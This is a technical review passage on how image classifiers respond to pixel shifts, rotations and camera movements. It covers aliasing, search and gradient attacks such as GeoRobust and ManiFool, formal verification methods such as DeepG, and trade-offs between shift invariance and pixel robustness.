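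When Chaman and Dokmanić turned CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, their network still gave all shifted copies of each picture the same label, but that label was right only 44.8% of the time. The same test supports Azulay and Weiss's claim about training, because a network trained on shifted pictures was 97.8% consistent on upright pictures but only 84.9% consistent on upside-down ones.

The guarantee covers whole-pixel shifts that wrap around, so pixels leaving one side reappear on the other. When Chaman and Dokmanić used ordinary borders and cut shifted crops from a padded picture, their 18-layer CIFAR-10 network had a consistency of 95.1%, or 96.3% with blurring added. The crops differ slightly at the edges, and each layer spreads the difference further into the picture.

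### Realistic shifts and large models

When a camera turns slightly, it loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains a new strip on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this kind of shift in *Lost in Translation*. They resized ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and moved a 224 by 224 crop within them. They used 1,000 photographs in which the object stays in view in every crop, so a failure cannot come from losing the object.

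The models tested included DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a huge collection of images; OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion captioned pictures; and AFC, a convolutional network whose design guarantees invariance to wrap-around shifts. AFC replaces ReLUs with polynomials because polynomials add only a limited range of higher frequencies, which blurring can then remove.

Shifman and Weiss checked whether a shift changed the label, and whether it changed which of 1,300 other pictures of the same class was most similar in the model's features. The "worst" columns count a failure if any shift within the range changes the result.

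Share of pictures with a changed result, in per cent:

| | Label, random shift of 1 pixel | Label, worst shift of 1 pixel | Label, worst shift of up to 9 pixels | Most similar picture, worst shift of 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1 | 5.7 | 14.4 | 34.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 34.8 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.8 | 37.6 |
| AFC | 1.0 | 2.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

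Shifman and Weiss's headline figure, that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the features of about 40% of pictures, comes from the last column. That test is very sensitive because, among 1,300 pictures of the same kind of object, two may be almost equally similar to the test picture, and a tiny change in the features can reverse their order. Labels changed much less often, but even a model as accurate as DINOv2 changed its label for about one picture in 15 under the worst one-pixel shift.

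AFC did best in every column, so its protection against aliasing carries over to realistic shifts. But for shifts within a range of 9 pixels, it kept the same label only slightly more often than DINOv2, and it was less accurate on unshifted pictures (74.9% compared with 84.1%).

Shifman and Weiss's remedy works with any trained model. Before classification, a program scores every 140-by-140 square within the 224-by-224 picture and passes only the highest-scoring square to the model. After a small shift, the same square usually scores highest again, so the model receives exactly the same pixels. A random filter worked about as well for scoring as one designed to find blobs, so the score does not have to locate the object.

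A counting argument gives a lower limit on the success rate. The small square can take 85 × 85 positions in the picture. One-pixel shifts extend the range to 87 × 87 positions, of which 83 × 83 stay in view whichever shift the attacker chooses. If the winning square is equally likely to be at any of the 87 × 87 positions, the probability that it always stays in view is (83/87)², which gives a lower limit of 91%. For shifts of up to 9 pixels, the limit falls to 42%.

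With the blob filter, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label 1.2% of the time, down from 6.6%, and changed which picture was most similar 4.9% of the time, down from 37.6%. Accuracy dropped from 84.1% to 82.4%. At 9 pixels, label changes fell only from 15.8% to 10.6%. The method handles only whole-pixel shifts and offers no guarantee for rotations, which alter the pixels inside every square.

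Vision transformers have another source of sensitivity besides aliasing, because they cut a picture into patches and attach information about each patch's position. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) found that some features of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 rise steadily from one side of the picture to the other, almost regardless of what the picture shows, so an object that moves gets somewhat different features. Pawlowsky and colleagues did not test whether this changes labels.

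### Repairs for shifts and the case of rotation

In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (April 2026), Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues tested whether a repair for shifts also helps with other transformations. They modified VGG-16, an older 16-layer network whose final layers give each position of the feature map its own weights, much as the five-pixel scorer does. They added global average pooling after several of the earlier stages, which gave each feature a weight that does not depend on position. Over shifts of up to 50 pixels, the average drop in accuracy fell from 0.09 to 0.05.

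Some sensitivity remained. In tests on MNIST, accuracy fell and recovered at regular intervals as the digit moved. The interval matched the spacing at which the network sampled its feature maps, as expected from aliasing.

The change did not help with rotations of up to 20 degrees or with scaling. The version that resisted shifts best had the lowest accuracy under rotation, although its accuracy was also lower before rotation. Averaging over positions removes information about where a pattern is, but a filter for vertical edges still responds less when the edge tilts.

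The shift results also apply less broadly than they appear to. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues filled the borders with tiled copies of the image, so whatever shifts off one edge reappears at the opposite edge. Many newer networks, including the ResNets that Azulay and Weiss found to be very sensitive to shifts, already use global average pooling.

### How much of the roughness comes from aliasing

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how much each layer contributes to a network's sensitivity to transformations. They apply a tiny transformation to the input, run the network, and reverse the transformation on the output. If the network is equivariant, the result does not change. Otherwise, it changes at some rate D as the transformation grows. The local equivariance error is

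LEE = average over pictures of ‖D‖² / (number of outputs)

Label scores have no position, so the output has no rotation or shift to reverse, and D is the slope of the scores with respect to the angle or the shift. By the chain rule, D is a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the layer's own departure from equivariance, multiplied by how strongly the later layers amplify it.

In convolutional networks, much of the error came from layers that skip positions and from nonlinear steps such as ReLUs, where aliasing arises. In vision transformers, the largest share came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches. In a 50-layer ResNet, each layer's share was almost the same for shifts, rotations and scaling. Gruver and colleagues conclude that aliasing is the main source of the error in all three cases.

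Aliasing can reverse the apparent direction of a movement as well as blur its effect. Suppose a feature map has 16 samples across and contains a wave with 12 cycles. The samples look like a wave with 4 cycles, and when the picture moves right, this wave appears to move left by three times the distance. Spinning wheels in films can appear to turn backwards for the same reason.

However, a rotation resembles a shift across most of a picture only when the rotation is tiny. Near the edge of a large picture, a one-degree turn moves the content by more than a pixel but barely tilts it. At the 30 degrees that Engstrom and colleagues allowed, the tilt matters much more, and it would change a filter's response even without aliasing.

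Gruver and colleagues also compared 410 trained classifiers. More accurate models had lower equivariance error, and at the same accuracy convolutional networks did no better than vision transformers. Adding Zhang's blurring to a ResNet lowered the error less than a larger model, more data or better training could. This might mean that much of the error doesn't come from aliasing, or that blurring leaves a lot of aliasing in place and training teaches networks to suppress it. The error was higher on medical images unlike the training photographs, as Azulay and Weiss's account would predict.

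No published study seems to have measured how rough the loss landscape is before and after anti-aliasing, for instance by counting local maxima or repeating the gradient attack on rotations and shifts. Local equivariance error cannot replace such a measurement because it averages squared slopes at the untransformed image. One broad, steep hill can therefore produce the same value as a jagged surface, and the error does not measure the landscape 20 degrees away.

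In tests on CIFAR-10, Zhang computed the probability of the correct label for each picture at all 1,024 wrap-around shifts and measured how much it varied. Blurring reduced the variation and raised accuracy against the worst shift. A network with the strongest blur that had never trained on shifted pictures resisted the worst shift better than a network without blur that had trained on them. But the spread of probabilities does not show how many separate peaks there are, and the tests did not include rotation.

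Chaman and Dokmanić's network has the same loss at every whole-pixel, wrap-around shift. It differs from an ordinary network with wrap-around borders and global average pooling only in how it chooses which positions to keep, so for these shifts, all the roughness in the ordinary network's loss comes from sampling on a fixed grid. Engstrom and colleagues' attack also rotates the picture and fills the empty corners with black, and it is still unknown how much of the roughness there comes from aliasing.

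## Whether a rough landscape makes adversarial transformations hard to find

A rough loss landscape protects a network only if every search an attacker can feasibly run fails. Engstrom and colleagues' grid search easily found errors that their gradient attack missed, so roughness did not protect the networks they tested.

Brute-force search works here because rotation and translation have only three parameters, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. With more parameters, it soon becomes too slow, and the attacker needs either a more efficient search or gradients that help find adversarial transformations.

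### The cost of trying every combination

A grid with ten values per setting has 1,000 combinations for three settings and a million for six. Six settings can describe a camera that moves and turns freely, three for position and three for orientation.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, timed grid searches on a 50-layer ImageNet network. Their computer took 251 seconds per picture to test 100,000 combinations of rotation, scaling and shifts, or about 400 combinations per second. The other times in the table assume the same speed.

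| Attack | Settings | Combinations | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shifts, standard grid | 3 | 775 | 2 seconds |
| Rotation, scaling and shifts | 4 | 100,000 | 4 minutes |
| Six settings, ten values each | 6 | 1,000,000 | 42 minutes |
| Separate displacement for every pixel, two values per setting | 100,352 | 2 to the power of 100,352 | Not feasible |

The last row gives each pixel of a 224-by-224 picture its own horizontal and vertical displacement. The six-setting grid is practical for an attacker trying to fool a network on one picture, but a developer testing 10,000 pictures would need about 290 days on the same computer.

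An attacker also doesn't need the worst transformation, only one that causes an error. For a given number of random tries, the chance of finding one depends on how common such transformations are, not on how many transformations are possible. They are probably rare when each pixel moves separately, because the effects of thousands of random displacements mostly cancel out, as the effects of random noise do.

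### How GeoRobust searches

Wang and colleagues built GeoRobust, a search program for cases between these extremes. It needs only the network's outputs. For each transformed picture, it computes the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. A negative margin means the network mislabels the picture, so the program searches for the transformation with the lowest margin.

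GeoRobust rescales every setting to run from 0 to 1, so the allowed transformations form a box, and tests the transformation at the centre. It then tests two more points along each setting, a third of the box's width to either side of the centre, and divides the box into thirds around these points. It repeats this with the most promising of the smaller boxes.

The five-pixel scorer, with its score used as the margin, shows why this helps on a rough landscape. The shift runs from −2 to 2, so the first three tests are at 0, −1.33 and +1.33. They score 0.6, 0.47 and −0.87, and the third is already an error. Dividing the right-hand third of the range leads to a test at +0.89, which scores −1.27, close to the lowest possible score of −1.5. A gradient search from a random starting point fails half the time on the same problem.

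To choose which boxes to divide, GeoRobust weighs the margin at a box's centre against the box's size. If the margin can change by at most K per unit of distance, the lowest possible margin in a box is

margin at the centre − K · (half the box's longest side)

A small K favours boxes where the program has already found a low margin. A large K favours big boxes, which have more room for an undiscovered dip. K is unknown, so the program picks boxes that would have the lowest possible margin for some value of K. This rule comes from an older optimisation method called DIRECT. Wang and colleagues changed it to pick some runner-up boxes too, because a graphics processor can test many pictures at once.

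Every box eventually gets divided, so with enough time the program will get as close to the worst transformation as desired. Wang and colleagues proved that after T rounds with n settings, the lowest margin found is above the true minimum by less than

K · (T + 1)^(−1/n)

Reducing this gap to ε can take about (K/ε)ⁿ rounds. If K is 20 and ε is 0.2, that is 100 rounds for one setting, a million for three and a trillion for six. A rough landscape makes the search longer because sharp peaks and dips have steep slopes, which make K large. Doubling K doubles the number of rounds for one setting, but multiplies it by 8 for three and by 64 for six.

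The guarantee is weak for the searches that Wang and colleagues ran. On ImageNet they allowed 150 rounds, which for four settings limits the gap to 0.29K, while testing only the centre of the box already limits it to 0.5K.

### Agreement with grid search

In practice the program did much better than its guarantee. Wang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction and scaling of up to 10%. The network's accuracy on the original pictures was 74%. The table shows the accuracy under attack obtained with each method and the time per picture.

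| Transformations | GeoRobust | Random search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% (2.4 s) | 58% (4.8 s) | 58% (4.7 s) |
| Rotation and shifts | 46% (4.1 s) | 51% (14.4 s) | 49% (29.3 s) |
| Rotation, shifts and scaling | 46% (4.5 s) | 49% (19.1 s) | 46% (251 s) |

With all four settings, GeoRobust needed about 1,300 trials per picture to match a grid of 100,000. Random search came within three percentage points with 8,000 trials. The landscape on which gradient search failed therefore did not greatly hinder either method.

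On MNIST and CIFAR-10, GeoRobust's results matched those of a 2,000-point grid exactly in all five tests, at 0.18 and 0.72 seconds per picture. This is a modest result, because each test varied only one setting. Wang and colleagues limited the program to five divisions, which leaves 3⁵ = 243 possible test points, and it used 244 trials on average, so it was in effect running its own grid search.

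### What "verified" means for GeoRobust

Wang and colleagues call a picture verified if GeoRobust's estimate of the lowest possible margin is above zero. The estimate is the lowest margin found, minus the product of the largest observed slope and the size of the box around that point. An observed slope is the difference in margin between two tested points divided by the distance between them. It can never exceed the true Lipschitz constant but can be far below it.

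Suppose the program tests angles 0.25 degrees apart. The lowest margin it finds is 1, and the largest slope it observes is 2 per degree. The box extends about 0.12 degrees to either side, so the estimated minimum is 1 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.76, and the program counts the picture as verified. But a dip 0.2 degrees wide fits between two tested angles, and if the margin falls into it by 20 per degree, the margin reaches −1 in the middle.

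Such a narrow dip may be unlikely when only the angle varies. The risk of missing one is greater with more settings, because the trials are farther apart. If GeoRobust spread 1,300 trials evenly over four settings, each setting would get about six values, or one angle every seven degrees. It instead concentrates them in promising regions, so other regions get even fewer. The estimate also covers only the box around the lowest margin found, and the true minimum may be in another box.

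The estimate is not always too optimistic. In a separate test on a 50-layer ResNet, GeoRobust found no error for 54% of pictures but verified only about 31%. Still, "verified" means only that a good search found no error and that the observed slopes make one seem unlikely, which is not a proof.

A proof would need an upper limit on K that holds for the whole network. Computing the smallest valid limit is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large networks. The provable limits are usually far too high. Suppose the margin is 2 at every tested angle and the proven limit is 1,000 per degree. Each test rules out errors only within 0.002 degrees of the tested angle, so a range of 40 degrees needs 10,000 tests. Covering three settings with similar limits would take at least a trillion tests.

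Wang and colleagues compare GeoRobust with methods that do provide proofs. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, they report 74.8% for GeoRobust, 70.6% for a smoothing method called TSS and 62.5% for DeepG, which computes limits on pixel values. GeoRobust's figure is an estimate, so it does not show that GeoRobust is the better verifier.

Smoothing classifies many randomly transformed copies of a picture and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, no small transformation of the original picture can change the result. Smoothing estimates the lead from a sample, so the certificate holds only with high probability, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. The method is also slow, with TSS taking about 20 minutes per ImageNet picture.

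### Proofs that cover a whole range of angles

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a picture that has an error within the allowed range. In 2019, Balunović and colleagues introduced DeepG, a sound method for rotations and similar transformations. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three steps repeated for every pixel.

DeepG first computes the pixel's brightness at a sample of angles and fits the closest straight line that lies on or below all the sampled values. It then computes a limit on how fast the gap between the brightness and the line can change, and uses this limit to lower the line until it is guaranteed to lie on or below the brightness at every angle, including those between the samples. A second line bounds the brightness from above in the same way.

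For example, suppose DeepG divides a range of one degree into ten pieces, and the gap is at least 0.01 at the middle of each. If the gap can change by at most 0.5 per degree, it can shrink by at most 0.025 over the 0.05 degrees from the middle of a piece to its edge. The brightness can therefore be at most 0.015 below the line, so lowering the line by 0.015 makes it valid everywhere.

This resembles GeoRobust's estimate, but the limit on the slope is proven. DeepG can prove it because it limits how fast the brightness of one pixel changes, which depends only on the differences between neighbouring pixels and the speed at which the picture moves. A separate program then takes the lines for all the pixels and works through the network layer by layer to find the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others. If the correct label's lowest score is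 higher than all the others' highest scores, the network classifies the picture correctly at every angle in the range.

If the proof fails, the picture may still be safe, because the lines also allow combinations of pixel values that no rotation produces, and the network may fail only on those. Narrower ranges reduce this problem, because brightness is closer to a straight line over a small turn. Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of MNIST pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees when they divided the range into pieces of 6 degrees. With pieces of 1 degree, they certified 98%, which was every picture that the network classified correctly without rotation.

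Their version, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's repeated optimisation with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel. In the 1-degree test on MNIST, it took 0.40 seconds per picture, while DeepG took 211 seconds on an ordinary processor. On CIFAR-10, the network's ordinary accuracy was 74%, and both methods certified 65% of pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees. DeepG took 40 minutes per picture and Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds. On TinyImageNet, which has larger pictures and more labels, Super-DeepG certified 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

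Letting the bounds on each pixel's value vary linearly with the angle is important for these results. A faster method, FGV, gives each pixel a fixed minimum and maximum within each piece of the angle range. On the same CIFAR-10 task, it certified only 23% of images, even with the 20-degree range divided into a million pieces.

In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid dividing the range at all. They bound each pixel's brightness with two lines from below and two from above, which follow a curve more closely than one line on each side can. They pass these bounds to an exact solver, which takes much longer than a layer-by-layer calculation.

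On a small convolutional MNIST network with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the second line raised the share of certified pictures from 20% to 48%. The other 52% remained undecided, with a limit of 30 minutes per picture. On a six-layer network with rotations of up to 15 degrees, the solver certified 2%, found counterexamples for 32% and left 66% undecided.

Even the counterexamples may not be real transformations. On a two-layer network with shearing, which slants the picture, the solver found counterexamples for 80% of pictures with single lines and 74% with double lines, and certified the rest. The counterexamples for the 6% difference apparently existed only because the single lines were too loose.

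Batten and colleagues warn that dividing the range takes a lot of computation, because each piece needs its own proof. Faster software has made that computation small in one setting. On MNIST rotations, Super-DeepG reaches 98% in 0.40 seconds, compared with about 91% in 28 seconds for the double lines on 6-degree pieces.

The computation needed for a proof still multiplies with each added setting. Cohen and colleagues divided shifts of up to one pixel in each direction into pieces 0.2 pixels wide, giving 100 pieces for the two settings. Covering the full range of Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack at the same widths would take 30 × 30 × 60 = 54,000 pieces. An attacker can find most of the errors in that range with 775 trials, so attacking a network takes far less computation than proving it safe.

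### Proofs for a moving camera

Turning or moving a camera can change the perspective as well as the position of objects in the picture. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, May 2026) extends the method of Batten and colleagues to these changes. For flat scenes such as road signs, a formula gives the new position of every point from the camera's movement. When the camera only turns on the spot, the formula holds for any scene.

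Durand and colleagues tested six movements separately, using 100 pictures from each dataset. When the camera turned sideways by up to 5 degrees, they certified 25% of the MNIST pictures and 7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. They certified none of the German traffic sign pictures under any of the six movements.

Despite that zero, the network may still read some signs correctly when the camera moves. The solver ran out of time in 178 of the 600 traffic-sign cases, and its counterexamples in the others could again come from loose bounds. Loose bounds may also help explain why the certified share of MNIST pictures fell from 76% for rotations of up to 1 degree to 0% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, since Durand and colleagues did not divide the range of angles.

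They also tested a network that tells pilots whether a runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of pictures for camera movements of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. These results leave the network's safety unproven, but showing that it is unsafe would require a search for actual errors.

### Gradient steps that follow the transformation

Gradient search can work better on transformations than the attack by Engstrom and colleagues suggests. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) introduced ManiFool, a gradient method that searches for the smallest transformation that changes the network's predicted label.

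ManiFool starts from the original picture and computes the pixel changes that would most quickly reduce the correct label's lead over another label. A rotation or shift can't produce most of these changes, so the program finds the small transformation that comes closest to them. It applies this transformation and repeats until the label changes. It runs this search for several other labels and keeps the smallest transformation that succeeds. It chooses each step size by testing several, and carries over part of the previous step, which helps it pass small bumps in the loss landscape.

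Finding the smallest transformation requires a common measure of size, because rotations are measured in degrees and translations in pixels. Kanbak and colleagues use the length of the path the image follows through pixel space as it is transformed. They divide the transformation into small steps, add up the ℓ2 distances between successive images, and divide the total by the ℓ2 norm of the original. The straight-line distance between the original and transformed images would be misleading, because it can stay the same while the path gets longer, as it does when a white pixel moves farther across a black background.

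They compared ManiFool with Manitest, an exhaustive method, on 1,000 MNIST images. Manitest searches outwards over a grid of transformations until it reaches one that causes a misclassification, so it finds the shortest path the grid allows.

| Transformations | Settings | ManiFool: path length (time) | Manitest: path length (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2 | 1.68 (2.6 s) | 1.54 (2.7 s) |
| Shifts and rotation | 3 | 1.40 (3.6 s) | 1.33 (23.9 s) |
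| Shifts and scaling | 3 | 1.41 (6.2 s) | 1.32 (34.6 s) |
| Shifts, rotation and scaling | 4 | 1.26 (3.1 s) | 1.25 (29.5 s) |

On a small MNIST network, the gradient method ManiFool came close to exhaustive search, with paths only 1% to 9% longer on average. Engstrom and colleagues doubted that a gradient method could do this on a rough landscape.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. ManiFool can stop as soon as it crosses into a region of errors, while the attack by Engstrom and colleagues starts at a random point in a fixed range and climbs towards the highest loss. ManiFool also makes several attempts per picture, one for each rival label. It follows differences between scores, which keep a useful slope even where cross-entropy is nearly flat, and that flatness is the main obstacle on MNIST.

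MNIST is also the dataset on which Engstrom and colleagues saw the fewest peaks. Kanbak and colleagues also used ManiFool on ImageNet networks, but did not compare it with exhaustive search there. An average path length can also hide a few images on which the search performed very poorly.

### A separate displacement for every pixel

The displacement attack has far more settings for gradient search to adjust. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) lets every pixel of the new picture take its brightness from a slightly different place in the old one. Backpropagation can compute the slope for each displacement, as it can for rotation.

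The attack has no fixed budget. It minimises

L_adv + τ · L_flow

The first term is low when the network gives the wrong label. The second, weighted by τ, measures local distortion, which is high when neighbouring pixels move by different amounts. Shifting the whole picture causes none, because every pixel moves by the same amount.

Gradient search works well for finding adversarial transformations. Engstrom and colleagues note that the attack fools both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist pixel attacks. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), people also judged the resulting pictures closer to the originals than those from two pixel attacks. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) likewise uses backpropagation to find the displacements that raise the loss most.

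This seems to support the conjecture that gradient search fails on rotations and shifts because they have so few settings. ManiFool's results also fit the conjecture, since its paths were 9% longer than Manitest's with two settings and only 1% longer with four. But extending Manitest's grid to four settings may have made it coarser, which would narrow the gap even if ManiFool did not improve.

With the five-pixel scorer, extra settings can help the search but not enough to cause an error. A search over shifts gets stuck at −1, where the white pixel is in second place and the score is 0.2. If each pixel can take its brightness from a different place, the second pixel can draw on a point outside the white spot, and the score falls to 0. An error would require the fourth pixel to become brighter. But that pixel takes its brightness from a black area, where a small displacement changes nothing,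 so its slope is zero and the search stops at the boundary.

The displacement attack also needs to move each pixel less than rotation does. Where neighbouring pixels differ in brightness by 0.3, a displacement of a tenth of a pixel changes the brightness by 0.03, about the usual pixel budget of 8/255. The attack can move each pixel almost independently, and brightness changes linearly over such a short distance. Near edges and texture, the displacement attack therefore resembles a pixel attack, and local linearity could explain its success just as well as the number of settings could.

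The displacements that the attack finds fit this explanation. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that attacks of this kind mostly rearrange pixels within small regions where colours change sharply, rather than bending or turning the whole object, whatever the weight on smoothness. Wang and colleagues exclude such attacks from their tests because they regard them as changes to individual pixels.

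A fairer test of the conjecture would keep the network, the pictures and the largest displacement the same, and vary only the number of settings the attacker can adjust. The attacker could first shift the whole picture by up to three pixels, then shift each quarter separately, then each sixteenth, down to single pixels. If extra settings help gradient search succeed, runs from different starting points should reach increasingly similar losses as the blocks get smaller.

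## Whether resistance to pixel changes and resistance to transformations help or hinder each other

Researchers disagree about how a network's resistance to pixel attacks relates to its resistance to rotations and shifts. Some find that the two kinds of robustness are independent, some that gaining one reduces the other, and some that a network designed around rotations gains pixel robustness without any adversarial training. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they made their networks robust and how strong their attacks were.

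### Pixel-trained networks under rotation and shift

Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search on normally trained networks and on networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ pixel attacks. They also searched over shifts alone and rotations alone.

Accuracy in per cent:

| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, pixel-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, pixel-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 99.3 | 98.7 | 92.6 | 80.2 |
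| Worst shift | 89.8 | 34.1 | 66.2 | 59.0 |
| Worst rotation | 71.0 | 72.0 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Worst combination | 26.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the pixel-trained network started out less accurate, so comparing the share of accuracy each network kept is fairer. Under the worst shift, the ordinary network kept 71% and the pixel-trained network kept 74%. Under the worst rotation, they kept 27% and 26%. Pixel training made almost no difference to these shares, as one would expect if the two kinds of robustness are independent.

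Engstrom and colleagues draw that conclusion, but the MNIST results only partly support it. Training against pixel changes left accuracy under rotation unchanged but cut accuracy under the worst shift from 89.8% to 34.1%, which looks like a conflict between resistance to pixel changes and resistance to shifts. Accuracy under one random shift fell only from 98.6% to 93.7%, so a test with random shifts would have missed most of this effect.

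Relying on a gradient attack to test rotations and shifts would have led to the wrong conclusion on both datasets. On MNIST, both the ordinary and pixel-trained networks kept about 80% accuracy under this attack, which suggests that the two kinds of resistance are independent, but grid search shows a collapse in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network kept 62.7% accuracy and the pixel-trained network 33.2%, which suggests that resistance to pixel changes strongly hinders resistance to transformations, but grid search puts the pixel-trained network slightly ahead. Pixel training may make the CIFAR-10 network's loss gradients more useful to the attack, so that it finds errors it misses on the ordinary network.

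### Combining the two attacks

An attacker can also rotate and shift a picture and then change its pixels. When Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD on transformed pictures, the drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the drops from the two separate attacks. They take this as further evidence that the two kinds of attack are independent.

If the two attacks were statistically independent, however, their success rates would not add up. Suppose a pixel attack fools a network on 30% of pictures and a transformation attack fools it on 40%. If they were independent, at least one would succeed on 58% of pictures. A combined success rate of 70% would mean either that the attacks succeed on mostly different pictures, or that combining them succeeds on some pictures where neither works alone. The result also describes attacks on a network that has already been trained, so it doesn't show how training for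 one kind of robustness affects the other.

### A strong feature that can move

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that the two kinds of robustness nearly exclude each other in an invented task. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature has mean y and standard deviation 1/α, and each weak feature has mean yα/√d and standard deviation 1.

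With α = 2 and a million weak features, the sign of the strong feature matches the label 97.7% of the time. Each weak feature has a mean of only 0.002 in the direction of the label, but their sum has a mean of 2,000 in that direction and a standard deviation of 1,000, so its sign also matches the label 97.7% of the time.

The pixel attacker may change every feature by 0.004, twice the average lean of a weak feature. This moves the mean of the sum from 2,000 to −2,000, so the sum has the right sign only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, so a classifier that has to resist pixel attacks should rely on it.

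The transformation attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions, where N is 49 if shifts of up to three pixels in each direction are allowed. Rearranging the weak features doesn't help the attacker, because they all follow the same distribution. But a classifier that uses the strong feature at its usual position now gets a weak feature's value instead, and the attacker can choose a move that makes this value misleading. A classifier that has to resist transformations should therefore rely on the weak features, which the pixel attacker can reverse.

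A compromise is to add up all 49 positions, which makes the answer immune to movement. The strong feature then contributes about 1 to a sum with random variation of about 7, and the classifier is right only about 55% of the time under pixel attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can do much better. The average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

where O(1/√N) is a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A classifier that always gives the same label has an error rate of 1/2, so with many positions nothing beats ignoring the picture.

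The proof depends on a strong feature that is a single number among many others, so it becomes unrecognisable when it moves. A wheel in a photograph still looks like a wheel when moved three pixels to the left, and a convolutional network applies the same filters at both positions. Tramèr and Boneh describe the task as much simpler than real data. The proof shows that a conflict between the two kinds of resistance can be unavoidable, but it does not establish whether this is true for photographs.

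The same task helps explain why combined attacks are so effective. Suppose an attacker combines two attacks, each with half its usual budget. If both attacks change pixels and the classifier is linear, each does half the damage it would do at full budget, so together they never do more than the better attack alone. But with a transformation, an attacker limited to half of the 49 positions can still move the strong feature out of place, then use half of the pixel budget to do extra damage. Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing helps the attacker whenever a linear classifier gives the strong feature the largest weight, and they saw the same advantage on trained networks.

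### Why a shift-invariant linear classifier sees only average brightness

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, studied invariance that comes from a network's design. They consider wrap-around shifts and start with a linear classifier, like the five-pixel scorer but with d pixel values. Scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. Over all d shifts of a picture x, every weight meets every pixel value once, so the average score is

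(sum of the weights) · (sum of the pixel values) / d

Suppose the classifier has to score every shift of picture B above every shift of picture A. The gap between the lowest score for B and the highest for A is the margin, and it cannot exceed the gap between the two average scores. The sum of the weights is at most √d, which happens when every weight equals 1/√d. Therefore

margin ≤ (sum of B's pixel values − sum of A's pixel values) / √d

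Equal weights reach this limit because shifting the picture then doesn't change the score. But a classifier with equal weights measures only average brightness.

Let A be a picture of a black dot on a grey background and B the same picture with a white dot, where black is −1, grey is 0 and white is 1. Without shift invariance, a linear classifier can have a margin of 2, the full distance between the pictures. A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the sum of the pixel values, which is −1 for A and 1 for B, so its margin is 2/√d, where d is the number of pixels. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 0.071.

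Each picture lies half the margin from the boundary, so the shift-invariant classifier fails after an ℓ2 change of 0.036 instead of 1. An attacker can make this change to the white-dot picture by darkening every pixel by 1/784, about a sixth of one brightness step in an ordinary 256-level image file.

Most of this fragility comes from the classifier being linear. A classifier that checks whether the brightest or darkest pixel is farther from grey would be just as invariant to shifts, but to fool it on the white-dot picture, an attacker would have to dim the dot to 0.5 and darken another pixel to −0.5, an ℓ2 change of 0.71. No shift-invariant classifier can do better on both pictures, because white-dot and black-dot pictures with dots in different places are only 1.41 apart. Invariance alone lowers the best possible distance from 1 to 0.71, and restricting the classifier to a linear rule lowers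 it further to 0.036.

Training seems to produce the fragile rule anyway. Singla and colleagues proved that a two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling and infinitely many filters, trained on the two dot pictures, separates them by average brightness. They also trained convolutional networks of ordinary size, which failed after a change of about 1/√d, as the proof predicts. Fully connected networks, in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel, withstood a change of nearly 1.

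### Shift invariance and pixel robustness in trained networks

Singla and colleagues compared fully connected networks with convolutional networks that are exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Both were similarly accurate on unattacked images, but the fully connected networks kept more of their accuracy under PGD attacks, especially when the attacks allowed large perturbations.

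Those networks differ in more than invariance, so a second experiment varied invariance within one design. Each network had 1,000 filters, each the size of a whole MNIST picture. With no padding, a filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. With more wrap-around padding, the filter can slide further. The network without padding gave two random shifts of a picture the same label 18% of the time, while the one with the most padding did so 98% of the time. The networks that handled shifts more consistently were less robust to pixel changes.

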